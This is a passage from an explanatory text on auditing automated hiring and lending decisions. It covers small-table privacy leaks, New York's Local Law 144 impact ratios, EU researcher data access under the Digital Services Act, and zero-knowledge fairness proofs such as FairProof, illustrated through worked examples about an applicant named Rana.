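| Table | Applicants | Disabled applicants | Disabled applicants' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 7 | 61.0 |
| People from outside the firm | 39 | 6 | 61.5 |

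Both tables would meet a minimum group size of six. But the only difference between them is one person, who already works at the firm. Colleagues who know that this person applied can subtract the second table from the first. The number of disabled applicants falls from seven to six, so their colleague is disabled. The colleague's score is:

7 × 61.0 − 6 × 61.5 = 58.0

If the averages were rounded to 61 and 62, readers could only narrow the score to between about 48.5 and 61.5, but they could still infer the disability from the counts.

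Leaving a small group out of a table can fail to protect its members in a similar way. If the table gives a total of 40 and lists groups of 22 and 17, the missing group has one member. Statistical offices therefore often hide a second figure so that readers can't calculate the first. They can also add random noise to the figures. Either way, they have to consider everything else published about the same people. The firm might control both its tables, but a university doesn't control what a government department publishes.

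### What New York's hiring audits leave out

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who rely heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must publish a summary of the audit that compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants:

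| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 720 | 12% | 1.00 |
| B | 3,850 | 385 | 10% | 0.83 |
| C | 150 | 9 | 6% | 0.50, but the auditor may omit it |

Without the last ratio, the audit seems to show no serious problem, even though group C's 150 people are enough to learn something from. If group C really had a 12% chance of selection, luck alone would produce nine or fewer successes in only about one audit in a hundred.

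An auditor who leaves out the ratio must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio by dividing one selection rate by another, such as 6% by 12%. The option therefore does little for privacy. If one person in a pool of 100 belongs to a group, the summary would have to show one applicant and a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, which reveals that person's result. In a pool of forty, like Rana's, one person is 2.5% of the data, so the auditor could not leave out the ratio.

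The law's larger weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them. Applicants also can't assume that a published audit describes the employer's own decisions, because the auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool.

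### Letting researchers see the records

An audit can be more thorough if approved outsiders can see the records without publishing them. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules for requesting data that isn't public took effect in October 2025.

A national regulator decides who qualifies for access to a platform's data. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, but it has to suggest another way to provide the data.

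Research under Article 40 must concern risks to society, such as discrimination. Researchers could, for example, ask LinkedIn for data to test whether it shows the same job advertisements to men and women. They could not use Article 40 to examine Rana's firm, which is far too small. Rana could not use it either, because it gives the person affected no right to an answer.

Researchers may have to work in a secure room or its online equivalent, where they can run calculations but not take records away. Staff check each table before it leaves and need to compare it with tables they have already released. This protects people much better than a public download, but it makes mistakes harder to find because a second team would first have to apply for access. Barenstein could check ProPublica's work without asking anyone because the data was public.

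### Proving that a program was fair without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets an organisation convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, Rana has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to her colour-blind friend. The friend puts the balls behind their back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Rana then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, her friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

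Computers can prove much more complicated statements. FairProof, a system that Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues presented in 2024, proves to a person how fairly a neural network treated their case. It works as follows:

1. The lender trains its model and publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the lender can't change them later without anyone noticing.
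2. A customer sends in their data, and the model accepts or refuses them.
3. For each possible value of a protected characteristic, such as sex, the program calculates how much the customer's other data could change without changing the result. The smallest of these distances is the fairness score.
4. The lender sends the customer the result, the fairness score and a proof that both came from the committed weights. The customer's computer checks the proof.

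For a simple example, suppose a lender rates income and payment history out of 100 and accepts people who score at least 65:

score = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × history, plus 1 for men

Lisa has 50 for income and 40 for history, so she scores 62 and is 3 points short. With these weights, the shortest distance to acceptance equals the number of missing points. A man with the same ratings would score 63 and be 2 points short, so the fairness score is 2. No man or woman whose ratings are within that distance of Lisa's would get a different result. If the lender gave men 4 extra points instead of 1, a man with Lisa's ratings would score 66 and be accepted. The fairness score would then be 0, and Lisa would know that her sex had determined the result.

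On a standard set of German credit data, FairProof took just over a minute on average to produce each proof, which was about 44 kilobytes long. That would be practical for most loans. But Yadav and colleagues tested small networks, and larger ones need much more calculation.

The proof hides the weights, but the fairness score reveals roughly how far Lisa is from the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Pawelczyk and colleagues used this kind of distance to guess who was in the training data. Lisa also needs to know that every customer received the same commitment. Otherwise, the lender could use a fair model for her and a different one for everyone else.

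FairProof's most important limit is that it cannot verify the inputs. Suppose the lender typed 40 for Lisa's payment history instead of 45. Her correct score would be 66, and she should have got the loan, but the proof would still be valid because the committed model did produce a refusal with 40 as the input. FairProof also would not detect bias that was already in the ratings. If Rana's firm marks women's experience too harshly and then feeds the marks into a formula that doesn't use sex as an input, the formula would pass the test.

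With the same cryptography, Rana's firm could commit to all forty applicants' marks before choosing anyone, then prove to Rana that exactly five scores were above 71.0 and that those five people got the places. This would prevent the firm from using a false cutoff to hide that it had given the manager's nephew a place. The firm could also prove to each applicant that the commitment included their own marks.

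This would verify the whole ranking without showing Rana any rival's mark, but it wouldn't catch the incorrect 76. A dishonest firm could also invent a successful applicant, since no real person would be there to dispute the marks. Someone would still have to check the commitment against real people and documents.

### What Rana would gain from an audit

An audit can help people who never complain. Rotterdam says it stopped using its fraud model after its own tests found bias that the city could not remove. The model was then no longer used on welfare recipients, including those who did not know it existed. But people the city had already investigated did not learn from this decision whether they had been picked because of the bias.

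Rana could use an audit as evidence, though. If it showed that women received four marks too few for experience on average, that would be worth 1.2 points at the weight of 0.3, and she missed a place by 0.4. The firm could then ask someone who doesn't know her sex to mark her experience again, without using anyone else's file. The average alone would not prove her case, because an examiner may have marked her fairly and other women very harshly. But statistics like these might shift the burden of proof to the firm.

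An audit is much less useful for an isolated mistake. Suppose an auditor checks a large sample of the firm's records and finds that one mark in a hundred contains a typing error. The five winners have fifteen marks between them, so if errors are equally likely everywhere, the chance that at least one of the fifteen is wrong is:

1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 0.14

This is a good reason for Rana to ask a regulator to check the winners' marks, but she can't tell from it whether any of those marks is wrong, or whether correcting it would give her the place. An auditor who samples records from several years may never open the file needed to spot the mistyped 76.
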